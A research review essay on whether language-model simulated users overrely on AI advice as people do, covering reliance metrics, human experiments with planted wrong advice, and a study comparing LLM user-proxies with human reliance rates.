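# Do language-model simulated users overrely on AI advice as people do?

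## What is overreliance, and what would reproducing it mean?

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe lawyers who filed a court brief with six nonexistent case citations generated by a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The lawyers could have looked up each citation or left it out, but they accepted all six.

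Companies and researchers who build AI assistants want to know how often users will overrely on their products. Testing this with real people takes time and money, so many researchers now use a simulated user, which is a second language model instructed to act as the person using the assistant. An experiment can test whether a simulated user accepts a false citation about as often as a person would, but it needs a definition of overreliance that lets researchers count cases, and a decision about how close the two rates must be.

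Researchers treat overreliance as an action. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is not a feeling or an attitude, which separates it from trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it, or trust it highly without ever assessing its advice. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what the person did. Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, is rejecting advice that was right.

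Automation bias is an older and broader idea that comes from research on cockpits and hospitals. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong instruction or alert, and omission errors, where a person who has stopped looking misses a problem that the machine also missed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds of error in one experiment. Participants acted on false alerts, and when the software failed to raise an alert, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than a control group that had no software.

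The lawyers' mistake was one of commission. An omission error would occur if a chat assistant left a penalty clause out of its summary of a lease and the tenant never opened the lease. Nearly all the measures of reliance in use count errors of commission, because they start from advice that the person can take or refuse.

### Counting accepted advice

The usual experiment uses the judge-advisor design, in which a participant, the judge, answers a question alone, sees the advice, then answers again. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this sequence. Four, often as part of larger projects, showed the advice together with the question. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, but it doesn't record what the person would have answered without the advice.

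Write $y$ for the right answer, $a_0$ for the person's first answer, $r$ for the advice and $a_1$ for the final answer. The overreliance rate is the chance that the person ends up with the advice, given that it is wrong:

$$O = P(a_1 = r \mid r \neq y)$$

The same chance given that the advice is right is

$$A = P(a_1 = r \mid r = y)$$

and $1 - A$ is the underreliance rate. A narrower measure looks only at people who had the right answer before the assistant spoke, and gives the chance that they abandon it for wrong advice:

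$$D = P(a_1 = r \mid a_0 = y,\ r \neq y)$$

On questions with two possible answers, $D$ is one minus relative self-reliance, a measure Schemmer and colleagues named in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definition: among cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the final answer was still right. The companion measure, relative AI reliance, is the share of answers the person corrected when the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

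These numbers can differ widely. Suppose a person answers 100 two-option questions with advice from an assistant that is right on 80 of them.

| First answer | Advice | Questions | Final answer agrees with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 |

The advice was wrong 20 times, and the person adopted it as the final answer in 8 of those cases, so the overreliance rate is 40%. The person abandoned a right first answer in 2 cases out of 14, so $D$ is 14%. Raees and Papangelis list another fraction under the name over-reliance, which divides the number of lost right answers by the number of all initial disagreements. Here that is 2 out of 38, or about 5%. The same person's answers therefore give 40%, 14% or 5% depending on the fraction used, and a comparison between people and simulated users means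 little unless both are measured with the same one.

The gap between 40% and 14% comes mostly from the bottom row of the table, where the person had already made the assistant's mistake before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice coincide, which is a good argument for using $D$ to measure influence. The overreliance rate is still useful because it counts the wrong answers that the assistant supplied and the user did not correct. Unlike $D$, it also works when the user never gave a first answer.

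A sensible person can also have a high overreliance rate. Someone who knows nothing about the subject, but knows that the assistant is right 80% of the time, does best by accepting all of its advice, which makes their overreliance rate 100%. A simulated user has to reproduce what people do with wrong advice, whether or not it is sensible, so behaving better than people is as inaccurate as behaving worse.

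Numerical questions allow a finer measure, because a person can move part of the way. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the formula:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears an adviser say 600, and settles on 460. The weight on advice is 60/200, or 0.3, which is about the average in such experiments. A weight of 0 would mean ignoring the advice, and 1 would mean adopting it fully. The weight doesn't measure whether the advice improved the estimate. If the true distance is 580 km, moving to 460 cut the error from 180 km to 120, but if it is 420 km, the same move doubled the error from 20 km to 40.

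An average of this number can also hide different behaviors. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, note that a mean of 0.3 can come from a person who adopts the advice completely on 30% of trials and ignores it on the rest. They cite earlier work by Soll and Larrick in which the weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. In their own experiment, 89 participants estimated the proportion of blue and orange pixels in a display, saw a machine's recommendation, and then estimated again. Plain averaging was the most common strategy. So a simulated user that shifts 30% toward the advice every time might match some people well but others only on average.

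### Building a stand-in for the user

A simulated user consists of a language model and a prompt. The prompt sets out the task, describes a role (say, a first-time tenant who knows little about contracts) and contains the conversation so far. The model then writes whatever the user would say or decide next. In symbols, the message at turn $t$ is a draw

$$u_t \sim U(\cdot \mid \text{task},\ \text{role},\ H_{t-1})$$

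where $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation up to that point. A program sends the message to the assistant, adds the assistant's reply to the history, and calls the model again. Running the judge-advisor design this way is simple: the program asks for a first answer, inserts the advice, and asks for a final one.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform for testing how assistants affect people, follows this scheme with a persona, a scenario and a goal that the assistant cannot see, for at most six turns. It compared six candidate models to play the user and chose Claude Sonnet 5. Five in-house experts, who did not know which model was which, rated how realistic the simulated behaviour looked on a scale from 1 to 10. This is a reasonable way to reject a stilted simulator, but it is weak evidence about overreliance. A conversation can read naturally whether the user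 accepts a wrong answer or catches it, and a rater would need to know how often real people accept wrong answers to mark either one down.

Simulated users are attractive mostly because human studies are costly, slow and hard to reproduce, as *SimulatorArena* (2025) notes. The paper tests simulators against 909 human conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Simulators with a profile of the user's background and message style did well, and their ratings of assistants correlated with human ratings at 0.7, where 1 means the same ranking. That is encouraging for ranking assistants by how much users like them. But a user can rate an assistant highly and still be wrong to believe it, so the correlation doesn't show how often simulated users overrely on advice.

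Researchers also use simulated users to train assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes doing this with reinforcement learning, where an assistant converses with a simulated user and a language-model judge scores the exchange. If the simulated user is unrealistic in some respect, the assistant adapts to behaviour it will not encounter in real users.

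Simulated users are most in demand for team evaluations, which score what a user and an assistant achieve together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that the field should run many more such evaluations. Most benchmarks compare an AI system working alone with people working alone. In their view, this steers developers toward replacing workers and leaves out abilities that matter in a collaborator, such as asking good questions or expressing uncertainty. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which making the assistant more accurate could lower the team's performance, because people found the more accurate system harder to predict.

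Team evaluations with people need ethics approval, recruitment and coordination, and developers change their models faster than these evaluations can be run. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose three tiers of evaluation. Standalone benchmarks come first, as a quick screen for basic ability. Surrogates, their word for stand-ins such as simulated users, come next, for rapid iteration on the design of the collaboration. Real participants come last, for systems close to deployment or for establishing how well teams perform in a new field. They do not want surrogates to replace real participants in this last tier, because they think current surrogates "likely underrepresent cognitive biases, fatigue effects, emotional states" and the diversity of real users.

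"Likely" is the right word, since their position paper cites the claim without testing it, but there is some reason to believe it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on pilots and other operators and concluded that attention plays the central part. They found that complacency appears in both experts and novices when other tasks compete with the machine for their attention, and that practice does not eliminate it. A language model reading a short prompt has no second task, and telling it that the user is busy may not have the same effect as being busy. The model playing the user may also know the answer. *ChatBench* (2025), which compared simulated with real conversations, found that its simulator could not replicate human mistakes before further training on human data.

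This makes reliance especially hard to evaluate in the middle tier. Kulveit and colleagues list appropriate reliance among the outcomes that a team evaluation should measure, but it is also among those most vulnerable to the weakness they expect in surrogates. A developer who screens designs on simulated users could discard the one that best protects real people from wrong advice, because the simulated users would not have followed that advice even without the protection.

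### Three standards for a match

A simulated user might meet at least three standards, and which one it has to meet depends on what the developer wants from it.

The most demanding standard in everyday use is a level match, which means that simulated and human users show the behaviour equally often. If people accept 40% of the wrong advice, the simulated user does too. Anyone who wants to forecast how many errors will reach a hospital's records needs a level match.

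An effect match means that simulated users' behaviour changes as much as people's does when conditions change. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. A simulated user that moved 60, 65 and 76% would be far too compliant but would reproduce the effect of the description exactly. One that moved 39% in every case would match the human average but show no effect of the description. The first would be more useful to a developer choosing between two interfaces, because only the difference matters. The standards are not fully independent, however. If a warning label cuts people's acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 20%, a simulated user that starts at 10% cannot show the same 20-point drop.

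The remaining standard is discrimination, which requires the simulated user to tell right advice from wrong to the same degree as people. A rough measure is $A - O$, how often the user follows right advice minus how often it follows wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a more careful measure. It defines the reliance level as the chance that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, then separates the score lost by following too often or too rarely from the score lost by following on the wrong occasions.

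The person in the table above followed the assistant in 18 of 38 disagreements and finished with 84 right answers. Suppose an ideal decision-maker who saw the same questions and both sets of answers would have followed it in 22 and finished with 88. Suppose also that, if required to follow it exactly 18 times, the ideal decision-maker would have finished with 86. Always following the assistant gives 80, so good judgment could add at most 8 right answers. The person lost 2 of those 8 by following too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and another 2 by picking the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. By their definition, this person underrelies on the assistant, despite accepting 40% of its wrong answers. They consider this kind of conflict a flaw in the usual definition. It seems better to keep both figures when judging a simulated user, since it could get either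 one wrong.

The overall agreement rate, the share of all questions on which the user ends up with the assistant's answer, is not an adequate measure of overreliance. The comparison below shows the same person and two imaginary simulated users, all with the assistant that is right on 80 questions out of 100.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Overall agreement | Right final answers |
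|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80% | 84 |
| Sceptical simulated user | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 80% | 96 |
| Indiscriminate simulated user | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% | 68 |

The person and both simulated users agree with the assistant equally often. The sceptical simulated user catches nearly every error, so a test that relied on it would overcount the team's right answers by 12. The indiscriminate one accepts wrong advice twice as often as the person does and does not distinguish it from right advice at all.

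The arithmetic behind this is short. If the assistant is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{agreement} = pA + (1 - p)O$$

and one agreement rate fits many pairs of $A$ and $O$. For the agreement rate to stay put, each extra point of $A$ has to take $p/(1-p)$ points off $O$. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, that is 4 points. At 95% it is 19, so a simulated user that accepts right advice just two points more often than people do could accept wrong advice 38 points less often and still show the same agreement. The check gets weaker as assistants improve, and wrong answers also become rarer in the data, so an experimenter who wants to measure overreliance usually has to plant them.

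## How often do people follow wrong AI advice?

When researchers plant wrong advice in experiments, people follow it anywhere from about a third of the time to more than four fifths. The rate depends on the task, the people, and what the researchers count as following the advice.

The most widely quoted figure, 80%, is correct but easy to misread. It comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave (2026), who use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

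In one experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident rationale. People with the chat opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it would mislead them. When they did, they gave its wrong answer as their own 79.8% of the time.

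The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reported that participants "accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time", but didn't mention that this covers only the puzzles on which they chose to ask the AI. Because they asked only about half the time, participants requested and adopted a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where the AI would have given one. The number a simulated user should match depends on the set-up. If the program always puts the advice into the conversation, that number is 80%. If the simulated user can decide whether to consult the assistant, it should also ask about half the time.

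The 80% also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The assistant gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach by themselves, and the group without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before showing the advice, so we can't tell from their data which people the assistant misled and which already agreed with it. The overreliance rate $O$ is high, but $D$, the chance of abandoning a right answer, is unknown.

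### Right answers lost to wrong advice

Comparing accuracy with and without the wrong advice partly gets around this problem. In the laboratory experiment, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, and people with access to an assistant that would mislead them got 31.5%. The difference is 14 points, or 31% of the right answers people would otherwise have given. The second group includes people who never opened the chat.

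The loss was far greater in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers. In one experiment, participants could query the model live. In the others, they saw answers recorded from it earlier. They could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

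In an experiment with 310 people, participants declined to answer 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it. Across the conditions with no money at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Participants were also more confident with AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rating with no money at stake was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test*, which appears to describe the same work, reported that accuracy "stagnated", but it fell by two thirds.

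In the last experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants with no money at stake probably adopted the AI's answer on between 54% and 92% of questions. The paper does not report this rate, so the range is a rough estimate based on declined questions and accuracy. When the recorded AI answer appeared automatically beside each question, participants declined 1% of the questions and got 7% right, so they got 92% wrong, which is the top of the range. Without AI, they declined 35% and got 27% right, which leaves 38% wrong. The advice therefore added about 54 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is the bottom of the range.

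Experts also get fewer answers right when AI advice is wrong, though the drop is smaller. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised study with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases included predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, for example one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%, and the biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, according to the University of Michigan's account of the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*,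 by Malcom and Smith.

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with wrong or biased AI | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, diagnosis | 73% | 62% | 15% |
| Laboratory participants, reasoning puzzles | 46% | 32% | 31% |
| Online participants, film details, no money at stake | 27.5% | 9% | 67% |

Wrong advice hurt the most knowledgeable people least. Knowledge probably protects against bad advice to some extent, but the studies differ in other ways that could explain this pattern. In the film experiments, people who could choose whether to consult the AI, and had no money at stake, did so on about nine questions in ten, compared with roughly half in the laboratory. A biased diagnostic model may also be right about some patients.

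Shaw and Nave's experiments give mixed evidence on whether ability predicts who follows wrong AI advice. In the laboratory, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers. In a similar experiment with 485 people, some under time pressure, the test score did not predict who followed the AI.

### Rejecting right advice

People also turn down advice that would have helped them. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave each of 400 online participants two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants chose one of five options, saw advice from GPT-4o, and chose again. The researchers had generated one argument for the right option and one for a wrong option, and each participant saw one at random, so half of the advice was wrong.

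When the AI's advice differed from their first answer, participants who saw no warning switched to it 66% of the time if it was right and 56% of the time if it was wrong. With a difference of only 10 points, they were not much better than chance at telling right advice from wrong.

The 56% differs slightly from both $O$ and $D$. It leaves out people who had already chosen the same wrong option as the AI, and it includes people who swapped one wrong option for another.

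Across all versions of the advice, participants were right 36% of the time before seeing it and 46% of the time afterwards. If they had always picked the better of their own answer and the AI's, they would have been right 62% of the time. The 16-point gap comes from both following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice.

The same participants also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. In this task, the rate of following advice depends on how far an estimate has to move to count. Among participants who saw no warning, when the advice was no better than their own first estimate, 85% of responses moved at least slightly toward it, 61% moved more than halfway, and 32% moved almost all the way.

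People also underrely on AI when they don't ask it at all. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, participants left the chat closed on 46% of the puzzles for which the assistant would have given them the right answer. In the experiment with 485 people, 170 consulted the assistant once or never. Its quality hardly affected them, because they rarely saw its advice. Some may be averse to algorithms in general, while others may have wanted to solve the puzzles themselves.

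Asking people to answer before they see the advice probably also makes them more careful. Bo and colleagues point out that committing to an answer forces people to think about the question, and that showing the advice straight away can produce artificially high overreliance. This may be one reason their 56% is lower than Shaw and Nave's 80%, though the two studies also asked different questions.

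### How people miss errors in longer tasks

When someone writes a report with an assistant, the errors are scattered through pages of mostly usable text rather than presented as separate pieces of advice, so the user has to notice an error before rejecting it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied this with 77 people recruited at two universities, who worked with a GPT-4 assistant on three 15-minute tasks.

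Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the ranking, the researchers gave the assistant a wrong order to defend. They planted 11 altered facts in its account of the article and 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices, in its travel suggestions. They also instructed the assistant to stand by any error that a participant challenged.

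For the summary and trip tasks, a participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. For the ranking task, it was how much worse the participant did with the assistant than without it. Scores varied widely between people, and Liu and colleagues present them as distributions, without a single average rate. A low score on the trip task is ambiguous, because someone who listed only a few sights could avoid most of the 20 errors without detecting any.

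The study's main contribution is a record of what people did while they worked. A browser extension logged every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste. The researchers split the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar windows, and looked for groups whose members had unusually high or low overreliance scores.

On the trip task, people with high overreliance scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing the text. People with low scores pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. Low scorers also tended to start the summary and trip tasks by scrolling through the task page before turning to the assistant. The groups with high overreliance never did this. On the ranking task, some high scorers went back to the assistant's list for every item, while low scorers read it once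 and then ranked the items themselves.

Nine people in a high-overreliance group paused for a while, typed and deleted text in the chat, and questioned the assistant, yet still ended up accepting what it said. Their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the assistant and added that "it convinced me". A simulated user may therefore object to the assistant as often as people do but still accept its advice too rarely or too often.

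The findings are correlations from a fairly small sample, and copying and pasting may be as much a result of trusting the assistant as a cause of missing its errors. The set-up also encouraged reliance, because the researchers told participants to use the assistant and adjusted the tasks so that they would need it to finish on time. The behaviours are still a useful target for simulated users, because they show where in the process an error gets through. A simulated user that returns only a final answer can't be compared with people on these behaviours.

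### What changes the rate

Experiments that change one condition and hold the rest constant give the best evidence about what raises or lowers overreliance. The table shows how often people followed wrong and right advice in two such sets of experiments. The puzzle rows, from Shaw and Nave, count only cases where the participant chose to consult the assistant. The LSAT rows, from Bo and colleagues, count only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

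| Task and condition | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, no time limit | 75% | 80% |
| Puzzles, 30 seconds each | 72% | 67% |
| Puzzles, no reward or feedback | 80% | 88% |
| Puzzles, reward and feedback | 58% | 92% |
| LSAT, plain advice | 56% | 66% |
| LSAT, advice with a disclaimer | 44% | 71% |
| LSAT, uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| LSAT, answer only implied | 37% | 58% |

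Rewards and feedback together made people much less likely to follow wrong advice. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They followed wrong advice 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often. Since these participants received both the reward and the feedback, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

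It is also unclear how much of this improvement came from scepticism toward the AI. The rewarded group did better even on a puzzle without AI access, where it got 64% right and the control group got 42%. When the assistant was set to give a wrong answer, the figures were 46% and 31%, a relative drop of a little under 30% in both groups. The comparison is rough, because each participant had only one puzzle without AI, but it suggests that rewarded participants rejected more wrong answers largely because they had worked out the right ones.

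Money alone helped in the film experiments. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Without these stakes, access to the AI reduced the number of right answers by 61% to 74%, depending on the experiment. With them, the reduction was 41% to 48%. Participants with money at stake asked for advice less often, but that can't fully explain the improvement, which was about as large when the advice appeared automatically. Even with money at stake, people with AI access said "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

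A time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy but made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice after consulting the assistant. This experiment therefore gives no support for writing a simulated user's prompt so that hurried users are more gullible.

Signals of uncertainty tend to make people more cautious about all advice. When Bo and colleagues highlighted the words that GPT-4o had been least sure of, participants followed less of the wrong advice. They also followed less of the right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. A plain disclaimer with a request to verify the information did better on the LSAT questions, where it improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, but it brought no such improvement on the jar estimates. The LSAT result is borderline, since the researchers tested several interventions without correcting for the number of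 tests. The disclaimer came with every piece of advice, so people couldn't use it to tell which advice was wrong. If the effect is real, the disclaimer probably made them read more closely.

Explanations did not protect the clinicians from wrong advice. Half of them saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. With a reasonably accurate model, their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for clinicians who saw only the prediction. With a biased model, the heatmap did not help them recover from the model's errors, even when it highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

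Trust in AI more consistently predicts who follows the assistant. In the laboratory experiment, participants whose trust score was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer compared with those with average trust. Trust also predicted who followed the assistant in the experiment with the time limit.

The effort needed to check advice should also matter, but these experiments give little direct evidence about it. The closest test was in the jar task, where one version of the advice left out the final calculation, so participants had to do it themselves to learn the AI's estimate. The share who moved at all toward unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%, and toward helpful advice from 91% to 67%. But leaving out the calculation made the advice harder to use, not easier to check. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked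 for answers elsewhere, so their data can't show whether the people who resisted the AI had checked its advice.

A simulated user should therefore match the whole pattern of human rates across these conditions, for right advice as well as wrong, rather than a single rate. One that always accepted 57% of wrong advice would nearly match the LSAT participants who saw plain advice and the puzzle-solvers who received rewards and feedback. But its rate would be 13 points too high for LSAT participants whose advice carried a disclaimer, and 23 points too low for puzzle-solvers who received neither rewards nor feedback.

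## Do simulated users trust an unchecked answer as often as people do?

In the most direct test so far, simulated users did not match people's rate of trusting unchecked answers. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) gave seven language models a choice that 50 people had already faced in an experiment, which was whether to use an AI's answer without checking it or look the answer up. When the AI sounded certain, people used its answer unchecked 87% of the time, while the simulated users did so between 0% and 93% of the time, depending on the model.

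### The human experiment

The 50 people took part in a study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), which introduced Rel-A.I., a method for measuring reliance. Participants play a trivia game with an AI assistant. They see a question and only the opening words of the assistant's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", then choose whether to use that answer or look it up themselves later. They gain points for using a right answer, lose points for using a wrong one, and score zero for looking it up. The points don't affect their pay.

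Participants never see the answer, so they can't catch a mistake in it. The game therefore measures how willing people are to take an answer unchecked, not the overreliance rate $O$, which requires wrong advice that a person can accept or reject. That willingness becomes overreliance when the answer is wrong. In an earlier version of the game, from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people played with an assistant that showed its full answers and was sometimes confidently wrong about obscure capital cities. They accepted 73% of the confident wrong answers.

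Wang and Hu worked from the Rel-A.I. experiment that compared five subject areas, each with its own assistant and 18 questions. Each assistant gave four answers with strong certainty ("I'm certain it's"), ten with moderate certainty ("I believe it's") and four with weak certainty ("It could be"). The table gives the share of answers that people chose to use.

| Subject | Strong wording | Moderate wording | Weak wording |
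|---|---|---|---|
| College maths | 90% | 59% | 15% |
| Abstract algebra | 87% | 60% | 12% |
| Philosophy | 89% | 53% | 6% |
| World religion | 84% | 51% | 7% |
| Law | 83% | 50% | 7% |

Reliance was 77 percentage points lower with weak wording than with strong wording, averaged across subject areas. The subject area mattered far less, and the largest gap between two areas with the same wording was about 10 points. People relied somewhat more on answers about maths and algebra. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be because people think of computers as good at calculation.

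### Putting the same choice to language models

Wang and Hu used two procedures. In the first, called a sampled replay, the model reads the question, the assistant's subject and the opening words of its answer, then writes either RELY or LOOK_UP. Each question starts a new conversation. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, they ran the 90 questions 48 times, reshuffling which questions came with which wording, and counted how often the model wrote RELY. They tested four small open models: Alibaba's Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 7B, Mistral 7B, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

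The second procedure reads off the model's probabilities instead of sampling its decisions. The model sees two options, A and B, one for relying and one for looking the answer up, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each letter. Models often lean toward a particular letter or position, so every prompt appears twice with the options swapped. If A means "rely" in order 1 and B means "rely" in order 2, the reliance rate for a question is

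$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p_1(A)}{p_1(A)+p_1(B)} + \frac{p_2(B)}{p_2(A)+p_2(B)}\right]$$

Wang and Hu averaged each model's probability of relying across the two orders, so a model that puts 60% on relying in one order and 40% in the other gets a rate of 50%. They did this for Qwen 7B, Qwen 32B, Qwen 72B and Mistral Small. They paired every question with one fixed phrase from each class of wording: "I'm certain it's", "I think it's" and "I'm not sure it's".

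Averaged over the five subjects, the reliance rates come out as follows.

| | Strong wording | Moderate wording | Weak wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini, sampled | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B, sampled | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| Qwen 7B, sampled | 10% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen 0.5B, sampled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small, probabilities | 43% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen 72B, probabilities | 35% | 22% | 0% |
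| Qwen 32B, probabilities | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B, probabilities | 12% | 7% | 1% |

Phi-3.5 mini accepted nearly every answer. Even when the assistant said it was unsure, Phi used the answer 77% of the time, while people looked up nine in ten of those answers. Qwen 7B rarely relied on any answer, and Qwen 0.5B looked up every one. The same test and instructions therefore produced one simulated user far more compliant than people and several far more sceptical. A developer can't correct the results by assuming that simulated users in general are too trusting or too suspicious.

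Mistral Small came closest to people. It used weakly worded answers at nearly the same rate as people did, but used confident answers only half as often. This gap matters because people mostly don't check confident answers. If some of those answers were false, a team evaluation with Mistral Small as the user would miss about half of the errors that people let through.

The simulated users also reacted less to the wording than people did. People's reliance dropped by 77 points between strong and weak wording, while the largest drop for any model was 35 points, for Qwen 72B, and Phi's was 16. A developer might use these simulated users to test whether an assistant that admits its uncertainty would make people check more answers. All of them would show less than half the benefit found in people, so they fail on effect match as well as level match. The two failures are hard to separate for the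 most sceptical models, because their reliance rates had little room to fall.

Models may also read the phrases differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models turned expressions such as "likely" into numbers much as people do, except that the models' own beliefs about the statement distorted the numbers. Similarly, a simulated user might give "I'm certain" less weight on a question that the model considers hard, but Wang and Hu did not test this.

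### Good rankings with large errors

The five subjects and three kinds of wording give 15 human reliance rates. Wang and Hu measured the level error as the average absolute difference between a simulated user's rate and the human one. Mistral Small had the lowest error, at 22.5 points. It was the only model that did better than a simulated user that relied on the AI half the time, whatever the question or wording, which would be off by about 27 points.

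Some models look much better on rank correlation, which compares the order of the 15 rates and ignores their size. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Qwen 72B scored 0.87, although its level error was 31 points.

This can happen because rates that differ greatly can still rank similarly. With strong wording in law, people relied 83% of the time and Qwen 72B 2% of the time. This condition had the fifth-highest rate for people and the ninth-highest for Qwen 72B, so an 81-point error moved it by only four places. A simulated user that relied half as often as people in every condition would have a rank correlation of 1 with them.

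Most of the ranking is also easy to get right, because the human rates fall into three well-separated groups, one for each kind of wording. A rule that ignored the subject and ranked only by wording, from strong to moderate to weak, would score 0.94. Qwen 72B scored lower, at 0.87, and its ranking reflects little more than the fact that "I'm certain" sounds more convincing than "I'm not sure".

### Differences between subjects

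A developer might accept the wrong level if the simulated user still showed where people rely more. Wang and Hu therefore compared the gaps between subjects. For two subjects $a$ and $b$ with the same wording, let $R_a - R_b$ be the simulated user's gap and $H_a - H_b$ the human one. Five subjects form ten pairs, and with three kinds of wording there are 30 gaps to compare:

$$\text{subject-effect error} = \frac{1}{30}\sum \left|(R_a - R_b) - (H_a - H_b)\right|$$

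People relied on maths answers 6.8 points more often than on law answers when the wording was strong. The gap was 9.8 points for Mistral Small, an error of 3 points, and 53.4 points for Qwen 72B, an error of nearly 47.

Two comparisons help put these errors in context. The first is to assume that the subject makes no difference, which gives an error equal to the average size of the human gaps, 4.6 points.

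The second is a repeat of the human study, since 50 new people would not produce exactly the same table. Wang and Hu estimated how much two runs would differ by treating each published rate as a true probability and generating artificial studies with as many decisions as the real one. In each subject, that was 200 for strong or weak wording (50 people times four questions) and 500 for moderate wording. Two such studies differ on average by 3.5 points in their subject effects and 2.5 points in level.

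| | Level error (points) | Rank correlation | Subject-effect error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the human study | 2.5 | – | 3.5 |
| Human average for each wording, no subject effect | 3.2 | 0.94 | 4.6 |
| Mistral Small, probabilities | 22.5 | 0.84 | 8.3 |
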